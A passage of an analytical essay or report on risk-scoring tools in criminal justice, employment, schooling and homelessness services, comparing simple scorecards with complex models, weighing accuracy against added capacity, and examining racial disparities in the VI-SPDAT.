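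The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current case and criminal record. According to APPR's official description, *How the PSA Works*, the PSA predicts three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence. The table shows the points used to predict a new arrest, taken from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020).

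| Fact | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 |
| Any misdemeanour conviction | 1 |
| Any felony conviction | 1 |
| Violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Any past sentence to jail or prison | 2 |

A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one misdemeanour conviction gets 6 of 13 possible points. A second table converts this to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and a local policy then matches the scores to conditions of release.

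The PSA does not require an interview with the defendant. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) reports that the developers tried adding facts from interviews, but these did not improve any of the three predictions. The points appear to come from rounding the results of a logistic regression, according to *Man and Machine*, so the PSA is close to the select, regress and round recipe.

### Matching COMPAS with two facts

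ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that 61% of those whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis. ProPublica published the data, and researchers have tested models on them ever since.

*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) showed that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS. A formula using seven facts predicted correctly for 66.6% of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and found that a logistic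 regression using five facts got 68% right, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

These results suggest that most of the COMPAS questionnaire adds little to this prediction. They are weaker evidence about complex models in general, because the studies may have compared one fairly simple formula with another. *Man and Machine* notes that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that its formula roughly adds up weighted factors.

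The percentage of correct predictions can also hide differences between models. In one of Lin and colleagues' datasets, 11% of defendants had a new arrest for violence. COMPAS and the regression were each right 89% of the time, which is the same accuracy as predicting that no defendant will be arrested for violence.

Using data from two other states, Lin and colleagues added ten more facts about each person to their regression, on subjects such as work and drug use. The share of correct predictions hardly increased, but the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people by risk, rose. The extra facts changed people's positions in the ranking without moving many of them across the 50% risk threshold, where the prediction changes from no to yes. An agency that fills its places from the top of a list would still benefit from the better ranking.

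### Eight models on the same defendants

Wang, Han and colleagues compared models more thoroughly, using AUC. They tested COMPAS, the PSA and several new models on 1,954 people from Broward County, and all of these except COMPAS on 250,778 people from Kentucky. The table gives the results for predicting any new offence within two years.

| Model | AUC in Broward | AUC in Kentucky |
| --- | --- | --- |
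| COMPAS | 0.631 | not tested |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| Short fitted scorecard (RiskSLIM) | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Longer table of weighted lines | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Additive model with curves | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Logistic regression on all the facts | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |

In Broward, the logistic regression was level with the best models. Its lead over the boosted trees was smaller than the usual variation from one part of the data to another, so it may well be due to chance. In Kentucky, which had about 130 times as many records, the boosted trees came first for all twelve outcomes the researchers tried, but by a small margin. For the six two-year outcomes, the best readable model was within 0.01 of the boosted trees.

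Wang, Han and colleagues conclude from results like these that readable models can perform as well as opaque ones. That is fair for the additive models, but less so for the short scorecard, which an applicant could work through by hand. In Kentucky the scorecard's AUC was between 0.027 and 0.069 below that of the boosted trees, depending on the outcome. The gap was 0.051 for any new offence within two years. This means that out of every hundred pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the scorecard ranked about five more in the wrong order than the boosted trees did. Jung and colleagues found a similar gap in their tests on 21 datasets.

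The Kentucky scorecard did worse because it counts only previous arrests and has only four possible scores. Its three lines give one point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five previous arrests, and the predicted risks for the four scores are 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Everyone with no previous arrests gets the same score as everyone with one, whatever their age or history of missing court. The longer table has 28 lines, each with a decimal weight, and closes about four-fifths of the gap. It fits on one page, but few people would want to add it up by hand.

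Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, give a general way to measure this trade-off. Let c(m) be the error of model m and L(m) its complexity, such as the number of lines. For each limit ℓ, the analyst looks for the model that

minimises c(m), subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

Limiting the number of lines in a scorecard can make it less accurate than the best model of any complexity. In Kentucky, AUC was about 0.051 lower with three lines and 0.011 lower with 28. The true losses may be smaller, because the researchers gave the scorecard software limited time and a short list of candidate lines.

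Where the training data came from mattered at least as much as the type of model. Boosted trees trained in Broward had an AUC of 0.689 in Kentucky, while a short scorecard fitted to Kentucky's own records reached 0.704 in the same test. The comparison is a little unfair to the trees, which were trained on few records and with a slightly different definition of reoffending. But a court that buys an opaque model trained elsewhere could easily get worse predictions than it would from a scorecard fitted to its own records.

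AUCs from different studies are hard to compare for a similar reason. COMPAS has an AUC of 0.631 in the table, but *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017) reports 0.70 for a different selection of people from the same county. That difference is as large as the widest gap between the boosted trees and the short scorecard in Kentucky.

### What newer studies add

Later reviews mostly agree that complex models gain little in predicting crime. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression and random forests performed about equally well. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts*, published in 2025, lists seven earlier studies that used regression-type models and reports that these models did best in five. *Man and Machine* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and suggests that machine learning may have little information to use, because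 most crime datasets contain only a few facts, such as age, criminal history and employment.

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports encouraging results for scorecards, though it does not settle how much accuracy a simple model gives up. Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. It is a logistic regression with 43 inputs that estimates whether someone will return to prison for a new crime within five years. Singh and Castillo used SLIM to fit whole-number scorecards to records of 17,542 releases, and required that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score. The scorecards were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller differences in error rates between groups.

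But Singh and Castillo had 17 times as many cases as the current tool's developers, and some of the gain may come from the extra data. RisCanvi also adds up weighted factors, so the study does not show whether an opaque classifier would have done even better. Equally accurate scorecards can disagree about individuals, though in these data they agreed more often than the theoretical worst case would suggest. Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of these scorecards assigns.

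One recent project found an advantage for opaque models. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a mental health team that could contact 100 people a month and wanted to reach those most likely to go to jail. Random forests consistently identified more of them than other kinds of model. In the final test, 82 of the 100 people the chosen forest ranked highest went to jail within a year.

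The developers judged their models only on the top 100 names. The complex model in Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study also had its clearest advantage among the riskiest defendants.

### Predicting how families will fare

The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction outside the courts, using data from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave research teams nearly 13,000 facts about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams then predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

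160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using complex machine learning. The best predictions explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship, and about a twentieth in the other outcomes. A simple regression did only slightly worse with four facts: the mother's race, education and marital status, and a measure of the same outcome, or something close to it, from when the child was nine.

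This is evidence that a huge file of facts may add little to a few sensible ones. However, the teams had outcomes for only about 2,100 families to train on, and the number of facts recorded about each family was roughly six times the number of families. A complex model needs many examples to learn which combinations of facts matter. It might predict better for a government with records on a million families, although no amount of data would show in advance that a parent was about to lose a job when a factory closed.

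### What people understood

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models predicted and how well people understood them, using two public datasets. In one, the models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese pupils would fail, so that a school could offer tutoring. In the other, they predicted which of about 21,600 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. The researchers assumed that the school and the assessors could each handle a quarter of the cases.

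The table shows the percentage of all predictions that were correct and the percentage of the top-ranked quarter that really were failing pupils or expensive houses.

| Model | Pupils: all predictions | Pupils: top quarter | Houses: all predictions | Houses: top quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Random forest (opaque) | 87% | 70% | 89% | 78% |
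| Logistic regression (readable) | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
| Decision tree (readable) | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |

Across all predictions, the best readable model was within about a percentage point of the best opaque one in both datasets. In the top quarter, logistic regression tied with boosted trees for the pupils, but for the houses boosted trees were seven points better than the best readable model. If assessors visited 5,400 houses, about 380 more of them would be expensive if they were chosen using boosted trees rather than the best readable model.

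House prices probably depend on more combinations of facts than exam results do. An extra bedroom may add far more to the price of a house by a lake than to one beside a motorway, and a formula that adds up separate factors misses this. The researchers had also removed postcodes, partly because of their link with race, although postcodes were always the most important input. In the pupil data, two inputs included events from the year the models were predicting, which made every model look better than it would in a real school.

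To test understanding, Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education for the pupil models and 168 who worked in property for the house models. Each participant saw one opaque model and one readable one. For each model, they had to work out what it would predict about a particular pupil or house, and then name the input that most affected its predictions overall. Some participants also got a post-hoc explanation of the opaque model from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs.

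On average, participants did about equally well with opaque and readable models, but they found the readable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed the top question was the most important, even when it wasn't. In the education survey, people who saw the opaque model without an explanation were the best at working out its predictions.

These results complicate the usual idea that an agency must give up understanding to gain accuracy. A readable model can still confuse people, as the decision tree did, and people can sometimes predict what an opaque model will do without knowing how it works. A teacher, for example, can guess how a model will classify a pupil who has already failed several courses.

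The study is weaker evidence against scorecards, because none of its models was a short list of whole-number points. The tasks also differed from an auditor's work, since participants didn't have to recompute a score, find a wrong input or argue that a factor counted for too much. The opaque model in the survey was a random forest, which was no better than the decision tree at finding expensive houses. The boosted trees were better at this, but the survey didn't include them.

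### Newer models for tables

Most of these studies used types of opaque model that are at least ten years old, and newer ones may widen the accuracy gap. TabPFN is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. An agency gives it past cases along with new ones, and it returns predictions within seconds. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, its developers reported that on benchmark tables with up to 10,000 rows, it beat boosted trees that had been tuned for hours. Boosted trees usually beat logistic regression on such benchmarks, so TabPFN probably increases the lead over simple models there.

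It is harder to tell how much that would matter to an agency, because benchmark reports often rescale the results so that the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0. If the best AUC is 0.76 and the worst is 0.74, a method with 0.75 scores only 0.5, although it puts only one more pair per hundred in the wrong order than the best method does.

Agency records are also messier than most benchmark tables. The Kentucky data listed some people as more than 150 years old, and the state changed its rules on risk assessment during the years the data cover. In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo had to write a program that applied complicated legal rules to establish who had reoffended, because some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. A stronger model can't correct a wrong outcome in its training data, and may learn to predict the mistake.

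### When the gap is small

A simple model tends to lose little accuracy when chance strongly influences the outcome, as in the Fragile Families Challenge, or when someone has already turned messy records into a few informative facts. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 medical review, describes a study of more than 220,000 heart surgery patients. Machine learning predicted deaths in hospital with an AUC of about 0.83, compared with 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk score.

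In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020) prepared the data for a scorecard by dividing facts such as the months since a borrower's last late payment into bands. Each band had its own weight, so the scorecard could follow a curve, but it couldn't capture combinations of several facts. Bücker and colleagues argue that lenders who insist on simple models lose money. Rudin's group, using the same FICO data, found that an additive model did best. Both could be right, because the two groups used different readable models.

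A simple model tends to give up more accuracy when combinations of facts matter and there are enough records to learn them from. The loss also grows when an agency insists on a very short scorecard, as Kentucky's three-line scorecard shows.

### A test an agency could run

An agency can measure how much accuracy a simple model gives up on its own records, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues did with a short decision tree and German unemployment data. It could test its current rule against an additive model, boosted trees, a newer model such as TabPFN, and scorecards of, say, three, five, ten and thirty lines. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, similarly want simple rules of thumb to be the benchmark for complex algorithms.

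An agency comparing models should give each one the same facts and past cases. Otherwise it can't tell whether a better result comes from the model or from better data, which is the problem with the Catalan study. Analysts should also put as much effort into preparing the scorecard's lines as into tuning the other models.

The agency should then test the models on a later year than the ones it used to fit them, as Singh and Castillo did with people released in 2019. The most useful measure is recall at the agency's actual capacity, although AUC and the accuracy of the predicted risks are worth reporting too.

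One year of results may not be enough to show that a complicated model is more accurate than a simple one. If a team can help 100 people and 82 of those it selects with the simple model turn out to be in need, the standard error is about four percentage points. A complicated model that correctly identified 85 could have done better by chance, so the team would need to repeat the comparison over several years before paying for it.

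## What extra accuracy is worth when places are scarce

An agency that pays for a more accurate model could instead spend the money serving more people. A school district can hire a data analyst or another counsellor, and either might help it reach more of the pupils who are about to drop out. The better choice depends on how many places there are, how good the current predictions are and what each improvement costs.

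### The prediction-access ratio

Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two options with a *prediction-access ratio*:

ratio = gain from serving slightly more people ÷ gain from predicting slightly better.

If the ratio is 3, a small increase in capacity does three times as much good as a small improvement in prediction. The agency should then add places unless they cost more than three times as much as the better predictions.

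Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues apply the ratio to agencies that want to find the worst-off. They measure the gain by recall at capacity, and the quality of predictions by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 is perfect. If outcomes and prediction errors follow normal distributions, and the errors are unrelated to the predictions, then

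recall = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β,

where α is again capacity and β the share of people in need. Φ⁻¹(α) is the cutoff with a fraction α of a standard normal distribution below it. Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with a correlation of √R² both fall below their cutoffs, which here is the share of the population that is both in need and selected.

Suppose an office can help 2,000 of 10,000 people and wants to reach the neediest 2,000, using predictions with an R² of 0.25. Both cutoffs are −0.84 and the correlation is 0.5, so Φ₂ is 0.087 and recall is 0.087/0.2, or 44%. The table shows how many of the neediest 2,000 the office would reach after various improvements.

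| Change | People in need reached |
| --- | --- |
| None | 872 |
| R² rises from 0.25 to 0.26 | 883 |
| 100 more places | 903 |
| R² rises from 0.25 to 0.45 | 1,087 |
| 2,000 more places | 1,380 |

About 31 of the 100 extra places go to people in need, while the small improvement in prediction reaches 11 more people, so adding the places helps about 2.7 times as many. For the two larger changes, the ratio is 2.4.

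Even when the ratio is above 1, the office has to compare costs, because a percentage point of capacity and a hundredth of R² may have very different prices. If the 100 places cost four times as much as the small improvement in R², this office should improve its predictions first.

### When more places do more good

Perdomo's first theorem assumes that the benefit of a service is normally distributed across people and that the agency ranks people by predicted benefit. The ratio is then √R²/α, where R² is the share of the variation in benefit that the predictions explain and α is the share of people for whom there are places. If both are 1%, the ratio is 0.1/0.01, or 10. When the benefit is all or nothing, such as finding a job, the ratio is almost always larger.

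Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove three results about finding the worst-off, using the same assumptions as the recall formula:

- As capacity shrinks towards zero, the ratio grows without limit, provided that predictions explain some but not all of the variation and no more than half of people are in need. With very few places, almost everyone at the top of the list is already in need, so better predictions have little left to correct.
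- Improving predictions helps most when they explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and there are exactly as many places as people in need. In both cases the ratio falls towards zero.
- For small, equal increases in capacity and R², the ratio is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of people are in need, and capacity is no larger than the share in need. It is also at least 1 if R² is between 0.2 and 0.5, at least 15% of people are in need, and capacity is at most 50%.

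They conclude that an agency should usually get some basic predictive ability first, then add places, and return to improving prediction only when the system is already close to perfect.

This advice applies to services that rarely hurt anyone, since Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues treat false positives as harmless. Perdomo similarly limits the theory to goods that benefit most of the people who get them, such as vaccines or tutoring. A fraud office, by contrast, can't make up for poor predictions by investigating more people.

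### German jobseekers

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then examined records of 553,980 unemployment spells among 274,515 jobseekers in Germany. They predicted how many days a newly registered jobseeker would be out of work, counting anything over 24 months as 24 months. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment there.

Their main model was CatBoost, a program that builds boosted trees, and it used 80 facts about each person's background, work history and last job. The researchers trained it on spells that began in 2010 and 2011, used spells from 2012 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on spells from 2015. They left the gap because an office starting in 2015 wouldn't yet know how more recent spells had ended.

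CatBoost's R² on the test data was 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. By screening 10% of jobseekers, an office would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and by screening 25%, 56%. To reach three-quarters of them, it would have had to screen about 40% of jobseekers. The formula for normal distributions predicts only 23% and 47% at the 10% and 25% screening levels. It helps show how capacity and accuracy interact, but an agency shouldn't use it to plan staffing.

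To simulate better predictions, the researchers shrank every error by the same proportion. Raising R² from 0.15 to 0.25 requires errors about 6% smaller. They compared the benefit of this improvement with the benefit of screening another 10% of jobseekers. The ratio between the two was highest when capacity was small. With random selection, it fell below 1 once the office could screen 10% of people, but with CatBoost's predictions it stayed above 1 at larger capacities.

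### A four-level tree against CatBoost

The researchers also fitted a decision tree that uses at most four questions to sort each jobseeker into one of no more than 16 groups. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker could explain it. Its recall was 1 to 8 percentage points lower than CatBoost's, depending on capacity.

The paper describes the tree's loss of predictive power as a "5% decrease in R²", which could mean a fall from 0.15 to about 0.14 or to 0.10. It almost certainly means a fall to 0.10, because the researchers compare the loss with the effect of adding 0.05 to CatBoost's R². The recall formula is also consistent with this reading. If 15% of people are in need and the office can screen 15%, a fall to 0.10 reduces recall by 3.6 points, which is within the reported range, while a fall to 0.14 reduces it by less than one point. The tree therefore lost about a third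 of CatBoost's explanatory power but a much smaller part of its usefulness.

An office could make up the difference by screening more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues look for the smallest increase in capacity, Δ, for which

recall of the tree at α + Δ ≥ recall of CatBoost at α.

They found that the tree generally needed more extra places when the office already had more capacity, because people further down the list are less likely to be in need.

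As a rough example, suppose an office registers 10,000 jobseekers a year and screens 1,500. According to the formula, each extra 100 screenings would raise the tree's recall by about 1.5 points. The office would therefore need about 250 more screenings to make up a loss of 3.6 points, and about 550 more to make up a loss of 8 points.

If a screening interview costs $100, those 250 places cost $25,000 a year, and CatBoost is worth having only if it adds less than that to the office's costs. But if each place were a rent subsidy of $15,000 a year, the same 250 would cost $3.75 million, which could pay for a lot of modelling. A loss of accuracy that hardly matters in a jobcentre could therefore be expensive in a housing programme.

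A tree doesn't necessarily make data collection cheaper, since the researchers let it choose from the same 80 facts. Perdomo points out that gathering more facts about people is usually the main way to improve predictions of social outcomes, and it costs money and reduces privacy.

A newer study, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026), suggests that a German office could do without many of these facts. The researchers sorted the facts in German employment records into five groups and added one group at a time. Most of the improvement came from people's past dealings with the employment agency, so a simple rule based on that history might be enough.

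### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. The system combined random forests and boosted trees, used more than 40 facts, and labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools prioritise high-risk pupils but didn't require it. The alternative to this complex model of each pupil was to look at the school.

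Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders and found an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

The system underestimated all pupils' chances of graduating, but especially those of white pupils. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, it predicted a chance of about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for other pupils. A school that helped pupils in order of predicted risk would have helped white pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races.

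To test whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity design*. The system labelled pupils high risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin of error, was below 78.5%. Pupils just above and just below that line were nearly identical except for their labels, so the label probably caused any jump in graduation rates there.

The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate comes from 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff for the label, and it fell to 2.4 points when the researchers doubled the width of the band around the cutoff, so the warnings may have helped somewhat or not at all. About two-thirds of districts regularly looked at the scores, and the researchers suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to act on them. The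 design can't show whether the system helped pupils far from the cutoff.

### Would the name of the school have been enough?

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils and tested them on another 40,000. One used everything in the data, while the other used only facts about the school and district, such as class sizes, average test scores and local incomes, so it gave classmates the same prediction.

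Each model picked the 11% of pupils it ranked most at risk. Of those the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference is irrelevant. If tutoring adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for any pupil whose chance isn't already close to 100%, tutoring either group of 4,400 pupils produces 220 more graduates.

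The argument depends heavily on the assumption that tutoring helps everyone in both groups equally. The full model's group contained about 1,720 pupils who wouldn't graduate on time, and the school-level group about 1,410. If tutoring got one in eight of those pupils to graduate on time, there would be about 215 more on-time graduates in the full model's group and about 176 more in the school-level group. Adding facts about individual pupils also raised the AUC by 0.082, more than boosted trees gained over a short scorecard in Kentucky's court records. But the researchers suggest that the school-level group might respond better to help because its members had higher attendance and test scores and so were closer to graduating.

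The school-level model also misses struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the pupils in the test were outside its high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these pupils' schools have fewer pupils at risk, so counsellors there probably have more time for them.

Agencies can also use a list of schools to direct help that no pupil could receive alone, such as smaller classes or better buildings. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this was "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. This reflects how segregated the state's districts are, and the researchers warn against assuming the same in a place like New York City.

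### When it pays to rank individuals

*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) works out more generally when an agency should choose whole schools or neighbourhoods. In the simplest version of its model, everyone who isn't already well off gains the same amount from a service. The agency can pay a fixed price to predict each person's situation perfectly, or it can rank schools for free by their share of well-off pupils and treat everyone in those with the smallest shares.

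If the share of well-off pupils is spread evenly between schools, from ρ(1 − g) to ρ(1 + g), a budget B spent on whole schools achieves at least this fraction of the most it could possibly achieve:

1 − ρ + gρ(1 − B/C).

Here ρ is the average share of well-off pupils, g measures inequality between schools, and C is the cost of treating every pupil. The first part, 1 − ρ, is what the agency would get by choosing schools at random, and the rest is what it gains from inequality between schools.

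Suppose half of all pupils are well off and predictions cost 4% of C. In the unequal district, the share of well-off pupils ranges from 10% to 90% (g = 0.8), and in the equal one from 40% to 60% (g = 0.2). The table shows how much of the best possible result each method achieves.

| Budget, as a share of C | Ranking individuals | Choosing schools, unequal district | Choosing schools, equal district |
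| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | at least 86% | at least 59% |
| 20% | 80% | at least 82% | at least 58% |
| 50% | 92% | at least 70% | at least 55% |

When the budget is small, paying for predictions leaves less money to help pupils. The price of predictions matters less when the budget is large, and selecting by school then means including schools where fewer pupils need help.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the model with household incomes in real school districts. They assume that predictions cost 20% of the budget, that the budget is enough to treat half the districts, and that administrators in each district can avoid spending on the best-off 30% of pupils. Choosing districts did better in greater Los Angeles and New York, but ranking individuals did better in Utah, where districts are more alike. If predictions were nearly free, perhaps because an agency already held the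 records, the case for choosing districts would be much weaker.

Outreach to prevent evictions also worked substantially better when it targeted individuals rather than neighbourhoods, according to Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues' account of a 2025 study by Mashiat and colleagues. The Wisconsin result therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rule about public services.

### How the goal changes the answer

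*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* shows that the value of extra accuracy can change even when the people, the data and the prices stay the same. Its example is an imagined cash-transfer programme in Ethiopia, based on a 2015 survey of 4,694 households, about a third of them below the international poverty line of $3 a day. The programme gives $100 a year to the households that look poorest on a short questionnaire (a *proxy means test*). Each questionnaire costs $13. The programme can spend its money on surveying more households or paying more of them, and it treats households it hasn't surveyed as average.

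The researchers first counted how many poor households the programme would reach. Paying slightly more households raised that number far more than surveying slightly more, but it also cost about eight times as much. For a programme that surveyed 20% of households and paid 5%, the larger benefit was in proportion to the higher cost, so the programme was already dividing its money well. As its budget grew, it should have expanded both together.

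They then used a measure that gives more weight to the very poorest. If a household consumes w a year and receives b, the benefit is

((w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ),

where ρ, which here has nothing to do with schools, sets how strongly the measure favours poorer households. The researchers set it to 3. At that value, $100 is worth about seven times as much to a household living on $500 a year as to one living on $1,000.

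Under this measure, finding a very poor household is worth much more than finding one just below the poverty line, so accurate predictions become more valuable. The programme should therefore have surveyed more households and paid fewer, and a new programme should have spent much of its early budget on questionnaires. An official who chooses between the two measures of success is also deciding, perhaps without realising it, how much to spend on prediction.

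The size of the payments matters too. With the survey fixed at 20% of households, a programme with a small budget did best by making large payments to a few households, and one with a large budget did best by making smaller payments to many. The best policy switched suddenly from one to the other as the budget grew, but not when the programme could also vary the share of households it surveyed.

### What an agency needs to know

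To work out what extra accuracy is worth, an agency first has to state its goal, including whether helping the very worst-off counts for more than helping someone just below the line. It also needs records of past cases, including people it didn't help. It can then test its models on those records at every capacity it might afford, and see how many extra places the simple model needs to do as well as the more accurate one.

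The agency then needs to know what each option costs. The cost of another caseworker or subsidy is usually easy to find. The cost of better predictions is harder to estimate because it includes collecting and linking records, training staff and maintaining the model, and only some of these costs recur every year. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues note that agencies don't always record what prediction costs them.

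Better predictions can also take longer to make. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* describes a mathematical model in which an agency gathers more observations before deciding whom to help. Each person's prediction becomes more accurate, but the ranking of people can get worse on average, and the agency can do less good than if it had acted earlier.

The hardest thing to find out is how much the service helps different people. If it helps everyone below some level of risk about equally, as Perdomo and colleagues assumed in Wisconsin, a crude ranking may be enough. If it mainly helps people who would otherwise have dropped out or lost their homes, finding those people matters more. To tell which is true, the agency has to compare similar people who did and didn't get the service, such as those on either side of a cutoff.

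An agency that lacks some of these figures can try a range of plausible ones, and Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues have published free software for doing so. If adding places is the better choice at every plausible price, the agency can decide without knowing the exact price.

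## Whether simpler tools are fairer: scoring homeless people for housing

A simple tool can predict reasonably well and still turn away more people of one race than another. American homelessness services are useful for studying this because, in about a decade, they have ranked people using questionnaires, medical records, time spent homeless and predictive models.

Since 2012 HUD has required communities that take its homelessness grants to use *coordinated entry*, the kind of system Eubanks criticised in Los Angeles. Each area assesses people in a standard way and offers vacancies to the most vulnerable first, so local officials have less freedom than they do with voucher waiting lists. The two main kinds of help are rapid rehousing, which helps someone find a home and pays part of the rent for a limited time, and permanent supportive housing, which gives disabled people a home and services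 for as long as they need them.

### One yes, one point

For years the most popular measure of vulnerability was a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which OrgCode and Community Solutions released in 2014. It spread to more than 40 states, according to *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019).

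The VI-SPDAT is a hand-made scorecard with 16 sections worth one point each, plus one point for people aged 60 or over. Two sections cover a person's history of homelessness, and four cover risks such as violence, exploitation and legal trouble. Another four cover money, daily activities, self-care and relationships, and the last six cover health, including addiction and past abuse. In most sections, one yes earns the point and further problems add nothing. Anyone can add up the points, but the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020) notes that little information exists on how the vendor chose them.

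The table scores an invented applicant, Ortiz, who is 45. The questions are abridged.

| Question | Ortiz's answer | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where do you usually sleep? | in a car | 1 |
| How long have you been homeless? | 14 months | 1 |
| Have you tried to harm yourself or anyone else in the past year? | yes | 1 |
| Do you do risky things, such as sharing needles? | no | 0 |
| Does anyone think you owe them money? | yes | 1 |
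| Can you wash, change clothes and get food? | no | 1 |
| Did a break-up or a family dispute cost you your home? | yes | 1 |
| Has drinking or drug use ever cost you a home? | no | 0 |
| Do you skip or sell any prescribed medicine? | yes | 1 |
| All other sections | nothing to report | 0 |

A score of 0 to 3 leads to no offer of housing, 4 to 7 to rapid rehousing, and 8 or more to permanent supportive housing. Ortiz scored 7. If Ortiz did lose an earlier flat because of drinking, admitting it would raise the score to 8 and change the recommendation to permanent supportive housing.

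But Ortiz might well keep quiet. Wilkey and colleagues quote an assessor in Minnesota who said staff used to tell clients "not to have any problems" if they wanted a place, and now had to ask them to be completely honest. A worker in Los Angeles described going over the questions with clients a week or two before helping them "increase their housing score". That may have been coaching, or may have given frightened people time to decide to tell the truth.

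### What the scores missed

In the conference study *Chronically Inaccurate?*, Rehn (2026) examined 57,767 Utah records from 2014 to 2022. The records covered the short VI-SPDAT questionnaire, the longer SPDAT and a family version of each. The short questionnaires gave less consistent results than the long ones. Two assessments by the same worker agreed more closely than two by different workers, and agreement dropped markedly after six months, partly because people's lives had changed.

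The scores also predicted outcomes poorly. Researchers in Los Angeles followed 71,747 assessments for two years and counted hospital or emergency visits, mental health crises, jail or probation, diagnosed addiction and death. The CESTTRR team's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* reports that the VI-SPDAT's AUC for having at least one of these was 0.54, barely above chance. In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, its AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.59 for four separate outcomes, according to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026).

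Wilkey and colleagues looked for racial differences in data from Portland, Seattle and Roanoke, Virginia. Among single adults, people of colour had 24% lower odds than white people of scoring 8 or more. For example, if 60% of white applicants reached 8, about 53% of applicants of colour would. The combined data for families showed no clear difference.

Race predicted who got the point in 11 of the 16 sections. White single adults were more likely to get it in eight, and people of colour in three: sleeping outdoors, lacking meaningful daily activities and being unable to look after themselves. The section on medicines shows how a question can favour one group without mentioning race. Applicants get the point for not taking medicine a doctor has prescribed, so someone who has never managed to see a doctor can't get it.

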